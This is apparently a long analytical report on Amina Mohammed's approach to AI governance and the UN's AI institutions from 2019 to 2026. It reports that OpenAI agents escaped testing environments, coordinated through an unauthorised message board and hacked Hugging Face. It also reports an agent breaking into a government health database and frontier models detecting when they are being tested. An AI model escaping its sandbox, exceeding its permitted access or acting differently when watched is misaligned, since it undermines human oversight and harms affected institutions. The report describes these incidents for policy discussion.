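1. For each goal, one or more of them searched for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. They accepted research on real-world uses, laboratory studies, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial applications.
2. One published study was enough to link AI to a target, though most targets had several.
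3. Another author, who had not taken part in the first analysis, challenged the findings, and the group discussed them until it agreed.

The 79 per cent is therefore the share of targets with some evidence of a possible benefit. A target counts whether that evidence is a prototype that worked once in a laboratory or a national programme. Weighting each link by the quality of its best evidence, from 1 for strong and general findings down to 0.25 for speculation, lowered the share of targets AI could help to 71 per cent. The count also depends somewhat on judgement. The preprint, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2019), put it at 128 targets.

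Mohammed did not mention that Vinuesa and colleagues also found that AI might hinder 59 targets, or 35 per cent (23 per cent after weighting). Since 134 and 59 add up to 24 more than the total of 169, AI might both help and hinder at least 24 targets, including target 1.1. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications that jobs require and so shut poor people out. Small farmers may fall further behind large ones that can afford AI equipment, which would hinder targets on hunger, and the electricity that AI consumes could undermine the goals on energy and climate. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that researchers and companies tend to publish positive results, and that harms may take longer to discover.

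They also found only a handful of examples of AI applied to the SDGs in countries without strong AI research. This finding is better evidence for Mohammed's argument about unequal access than the 79 per cent figure is for her hopes for the goals.

In a newer systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, 44.4 per cent of the adopted uses related directly to industry, innovation and infrastructure and 27.2 per cent to health. None related directly to the goals on poverty, gender equality, clean water, energy or life on land. AI can still affect those goals indirectly, as when a health tool makes a family less poor. But people have taken up AI for a much narrower set of purposes than "nearly 80 per cent" suggests.

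### "The first truly universal agreement"

Mohammed also told the meeting that the Compact included the "first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI, though there are two earlier candidates for that description.

In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The UN's news service called it a "first-ever global agreement" in *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. States apply it voluntarily, and some that adopted it are known to use AI for such surveillance, as Inter Press Service noted in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was outside UNESCO at the time and rejoined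 only in 2023, so Mohammed could fairly say that the agreement was not truly universal.

The second and stronger candidate is the resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that the General Assembly adopted in March 2024. The United States proposed it, 123 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote, which meant it had the support of all 193 UN members, according to the Associated Press' *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024). DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) quoted the US ambassador as saying that members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". *Global Digital Compact* (2025), by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes this resolution and a July 2024 resolution on capacity-building as the first truly global UN effort to regulate AI.

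It is safer to make the narrower claim that the Compact was the first agreement across the UN's membership to create standing international arrangements for AI. However, Russia announced that it was "distancing itself from the consensus" on both the Pact and the Compact, according to TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection*.

### Objections to the Compact

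The most obvious objection to the Compact is that it is not binding. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) contrasts it with the Council of Europe's AI convention of May 2024, the first binding treaty on AI. ICT4Peace, commenting on the zero draft, wanted a mechanism to hold states accountable for their own digital conduct. The South Centre (2024) argued that a binding UN agreement on new rights in data and AI was unlikely soon and would take a long time to negotiate. This is a good defence of a voluntary text, but it does not excuse vagueness, since voluntary commitments can still be specific. The zero draft, for example, included a voluntary $100 million fund with a date attached.

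Others thought governments had too much control. The Naumann Foundation says that states negotiated the Compact almost alone, and that moving digital discussions to New York made it harder for civil society groups to take part. The organisers could point to wide consultation. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024) counts 15 meetings and thematic sessions with over 5,000 participants, and more than 400 written contributions. But people who spoke at a consultation could not break silence to object to a later draft, as a government could. The best reply is that states have to make their own commitments, and that the Compact keeps the Internet Governance Forum, where companies, engineers and civil society meet governments, as the main place to discuss the internet.

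Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) praised the draft for making human rights a principle behind every objective. The Naumann Foundation says the wording grew vaguer with each revision. Its example is a digital rights advisory service under the UN human rights office, which it says ended up available only "upon request". The zero draft already had the service working on request. States later stopped asking for a proposal to establish it and only acknowledged the office's existing advice, which would continue "with voluntary resources".

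The weaker reference to UNESCO's recommendation may matter more for AI, because UNESCO explicitly opposes mass surveillance and social scoring in that text. States instead promised that their surveillance laws would comply with international law. However, they put human rights in the title of the third objective and kept a commitment to refrain from internet shutdowns.

Bot Populi's article on the fourth revision instead criticizes the Compact for relying on private investment to fix inequalities that private companies helped create. It warns that AI could follow the pattern of mobile internet, which many people within reach of a network still cannot afford. Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. Smaller groups such as Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in several of those languages, but the announcement drove investors away from local businesses. The article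 calls for public funding for computing power, perhaps from a tax on large digital platforms.

Defenders of the Compact can answer that states called for more development aid for digital projects, and that private money was easier to get than a new global tax. They can also cite the principle on market power, but the main commitment that follows from it is to help small firms compete. Mohammed described the same concentration of power in her September message and proposed partnerships and shared resources as remedies, but she did not propose taxing the companies or limiting their market power.

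## From the Compact to UN institutions, 2025–2026

In the two years after the Compact, the UN set up the two AI bodies that states had promised, and Guterres proposed a fund to go with them. Mohammed appears to have said little about AI in public during that time. Guterres, his technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, and ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin made most of the UN's case.

### Mohammed's statements since the Compact

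When the General Assembly discussed a report on Africa's development in July 2025, Mohammed told delegates that the continent must "bet on youth". Africa will have more than 850 million young people by 2050, according to UN News' *‘Bet on youth’ to realise Africa’s digital potential, UN deputy chief says*. Mohammed called for immediate investment in science and technology teaching and in digital infrastructure. She also argued for social protection, such as health insurance, because it gives societies the stability to take risks and innovate. Only 19 per cent of people in Africa had any social protection in 2023, compared with 53 per cent worldwide.

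According to the report under discussion, 34 per cent of African women and 45 per cent of African men were online in 2024. African women were therefore about 24 per cent less likely than African men to be online, compared with a gap of 7 per cent worldwide. The report also found that 98 per cent of young Africans leave school without basic skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

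Mohammed's reported remarks do not mention AI, but they are relevant to it because a country cannot staff an AI centre without people who know some mathematics. Educating those people takes a long time, however. A child who started school at six in 2025 will be 18 in 2037, seven years after the SDG deadline.

ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva is the UN's best-known AI event, but Mohammed does not appear to have spoken there in 2025 or 2026. *Keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026) opened this year's summit on 8 July. The day before, while the first Global Dialogue was finishing in Geneva, reporters at UN headquarters in New York asked Mohammed whether she was seeking Guterres's job.

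### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue together in August 2025, after talks led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. The Panel assesses the evidence on AI and presents a report each year to the Dialogue, where governments discuss it (the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*).

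The Panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, not for a government or company. Guterres announced their appointment in New Delhi in February 2026, and they first met around the start of March. The co-chairs, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report at a press conference on 1 July (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

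Newspapers emphasized different parts of it. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) led with uneven adoption, while Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, quoted the Panel's warning that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or in the hands of people who mean to cause it. Both subjects fall within the Panel's remit.

States dropped early warnings from the Panel's duties while negotiating the Compact. Guterres still called the Panel "the world's early-warning system" when he opened applications in September 2025, and it has since published short briefs between its annual reports. One in September 2026 described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments that July. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated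 through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The brief was prompt and useful, but it was not quite an early warning because the incident had already happened.

Mohammed welcomed the plan for a Panel in September 2024, although she had mostly asked for access, skills and fair data. The Panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building is closer to those requests.

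### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is nearly the "global townhall" that Mohammed asked for in 2021. Leaders from more than 160 countries attended the first one, on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. Most of the detailed work took place in smaller sessions, each chaired jointly by a government and someone from outside government. Speakers suggested priorities that the Dialogue's co-chairs could draw on for a summary. The Dialogue does not make rules. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

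allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported Guterres's later statement that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, since all 193 UN members had a part in the General Assembly's decisions on AI in 2024. He probably meant international meetings devoted to AI. Interest has grown since 2023, when Mohammed counted 14 speakers who raised AI in the General Assembly debate. In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements.

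One of the July sessions dealt with Mohammed's main subject, and the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026) provides an automatic transcript of it. Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, described two divides. Some countries lack affordable computing power and skills. In others, AI is already arriving through vendors and government purchasing faster than institutions can adapt.

El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, gave an example of both. He said the government had given out over 1.2 million laptops and tablets and had agreed with Elon Musk that every public school pupil would get a free AI tutor from Musk's company xAI. In mountain districts with poor connections, pupils who received laptops played solitaire on them.

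At the same session, an official from the UN's disaster risk office said that countries should not come to depend on technologies they cannot question, adapt or govern. Her warning fits El Salvador's national tutoring system, which one foreign company, xAI, supplies free, though she was not talking about that country. Pupils gain access to AI, but xAI largely decides how the tutor behaves, so Mohammed's 2019 question about whom AI empowers has no simple answer here.

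### The capacity network and the fund

In her message to the China–Zambia meeting, Mohammed cited proposals for a network of AI centres and a global fund. The network has made more progress. More than 20 states had nominated centres by July 2026, according to Guterres (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In September Gill's office launched a related tool, a step-by-step method for writing a costed national AI strategy. Lesotho was the first country to use it, and started with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce (the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026)).

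The fund has mainly changed its name. It was the Global Fund on AI for the SDGs in Mohammed's message, the Global Fund for AI Capacity Development in September 2025, the Global Fund for AI in July 2026 and the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building in November. The steps behind the names were these:

1. By September 2025 Guterres had given states the financing options that the Compact requested. They included charitable money, loans on easy terms, credits for computing time, and regional centres that several countries would share. He then promised to consult governments and possible funders (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*).
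2. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*).
3. In July he said he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations.
4. In late November the fund was still a proposal, with no public sign of money pledged to it.

The target is 30 times the $100 million in the Compact's first draft. It is still small beside private spending. Guterres said in July that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and $3 billion is 0.6 per cent of that. (Johnson's report of the speech gives the figure as $500 trillion, which is several times the size of the world economy.)

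A network without a fund can share courses, data and advice, but it cannot buy many chips. Mohammed called for fair access to computing power in May 2024, but this is the area where the UN has delivered least.

### The development-first argument

Mohammed's speeches and much of the UN's work on AI share a way of thinking that one could call *development-first*. Neither she nor Guterres has laid it out as a formal argument, but it would go something like this:

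1. AI's gains and harms fall unequally. Countries with computing power, data and skills collect most of the gains, and vulnerable people suffer more of the harms.
2. A country that lacks those things cannot adapt AI to its needs, test it properly or enforce rules on it.
3. So access and capacity should come first, and other risks matter largely through their effect on development.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. In 2024, Mohammed applied the premise to AI's risks as well as its benefits, calling the risks "equally uneven". Opp's account of AI arriving faster than institutions can cope supports the second.

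The premises show that countries need capacity, but they do not support the conclusion that capacity should come before controls on the companies that build the most powerful systems. Mohammed did not claim that it should, and she asked for guardrails and accountability in the same speeches. Objections to the order of priorities therefore apply to the framing more than to her. The critics below were not addressing her.

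### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Some of the worst possible harms from AI start with a few developers, not with unequal access, and could reach everyone. A well-equipped AI centre in Lusaka, for example, could not prevent a model from escaping its developer's control in California. Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025, before the Panel existed, that scientists still do not know how to design AI that reliably follows instructions and does no harm. He listed loss of human control and help with biological weapons among the risks (the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*).

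Bogdan-Martin came closest to the view this objection is aimed at. In 2025 she said the biggest risk was the race to embed AI everywhere without understanding its effects on people and the planet, rather than AI eliminating humanity (Global Issues' *UN summit confronts AI's dawn of wonders and warnings* (2025)). The incidents of 2026 make it harder to set aside the danger of AI eliminating humanity. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI on the same day that Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

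A defender of the development-first view can reply that capacity is partly a safety measure. Models are less safe in many languages that their developers hardly test, and local experts can find failures that an English-language test would miss. If more countries had competent testers, they would also rely less on what companies report about their own products. This reply is good for harms that appear once people are using a system, but weaker for loss of control. Bengio told the Dialogue that frontier models can already detect when they are being tested. That is a problem even for the best laboratories, and a new centre with a small budget is unlikely to solve it.

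Guterres no longer treats inequality as the central problem. In Geneva he put safety first among four priorities and capacity third. In September 2026 he named runaway AI, climate change and inequality as three separate "existential threats" (Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026)). Mohammed does not seem to have said whether she agrees.

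### Access before safeguards

France argued at the Security Council in September 2026 that the Council should deal with AI because the technology puts dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people. France was not criticising aid to poorer countries, but its point bears on any plan to widen access. Mohammed wanted expertise and training data "made available to everyone who needs them", and the Dialogue's remit includes open AI models, which developers cannot take back once someone has downloaded them.

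The risk of wider access to AI depends on what people are getting access to. Crop forecasts, recordings of a local language and a course for civil servants are of little use to anyone planning an attack. The danger comes from a fairly narrow set of abilities in the strongest models, and developers can restrict those without keeping a health ministry from using AI. Vendors are already selling AI in poorer countries, so holding back training and testing would not keep it out, but would leave officials there without the means to check the systems they have.

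That answer does not cover open models whose general abilities are strong enough to be dangerous, because a criminal can download the same model as a ministry. The UN's plans for open models and computing power would need a rule about which models to support, and Mohammed did not propose one.

### The American objection

The United States rejects much of the project. In September 2025, its representative told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes tyrannical uses of AI more likely. He also said that "ideological fixations" on social equity and on "so-called 'existential risks'" endanger progress, rejecting both the development-first view and its safety-minded critics. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,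 told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

None of the UN's new institutions has anything like centralised control. The Panel writes assessments, the Dialogue holds discussions and the fund, if it is ever created, would pay for training and equipment. Mohammed had also warned against slow, top-down approaches in Barcelona. These points answer the charge as the United States put it in 2025. Kratsios's worry about drift is harder to dismiss, because Mohammed asked for harmonised regulation in 2024 and Guterres now wants common baselines for the most advanced systems.

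Developing countries reply that someone will write the rules for them in any case. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that they should not just receive standards they had little part in making, as Dunya News reported in *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). That is a strong argument for including them, but it does not give the UN power over the American companies that build many of the leading models. The United States has been willing to sign a narrower agreement, with China, on AI incidents. Such agreements may do more about the worst risks in the near term than the Dialogue can, though the other 191 UN members are not party to them.

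### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres used it to call on states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI's risks. "Put simply, we need a common foundation for AI safety," he said. The framework would include:

- common approaches to testing
- safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements
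- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

The last item applies the development argument to safety. In her May 2024 speech, Mohammed listed equity and effective governance as separate conditions. In Bridgetown, Guterres treated unequal capacity as a weakness in safety, because a standard that only rich countries can apply leaves everyone else exposed to the same systems. He said that models must not advance faster than people's capacity to control their safety, and that AI must reduce inequality.

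In response to questions, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. A small country could write that into a contract without waiting for a treaty, as long as the seller wanted its business enough to agree. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested more leverage by making access to markets depend on whether companies accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

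Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Microsoft sells AI, so it would gain from that faster spread. The two statements are compatible only if the systems that spread have been tested where people will use them, and there is no framework yet for arranging this.

### The end of the term

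Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and Mohammed's term ends with his. On 4 December the Security Council still had not agreed on a successor to Guterres, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree.

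Seven people were candidates for Secretary-General in September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026) shows six of them at a UN town hall: four women, Michelle Bachelet, Rebeca Grynspan, María Fernanda Espinosa and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, and two men, Rafael Grossi and Macky Sall. Whoever gets the post will inherit an AI fund that has no money, a call for talks on safety and a second Dialogue scheduled for May. The new Secretary-General will also choose a deputy, so Mohammed's successor has not been named.

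Mohammed told reporters in July that she was "not a candidate" for secretary-general and that Latin America and the Caribbean could provide a woman for the job. She wanted to finish the work she had been given and then take up a "more attractive job at home in Nigeria", according to Xinhua's *UN deputy chief denies intention of running for next secretary-general* (2026).
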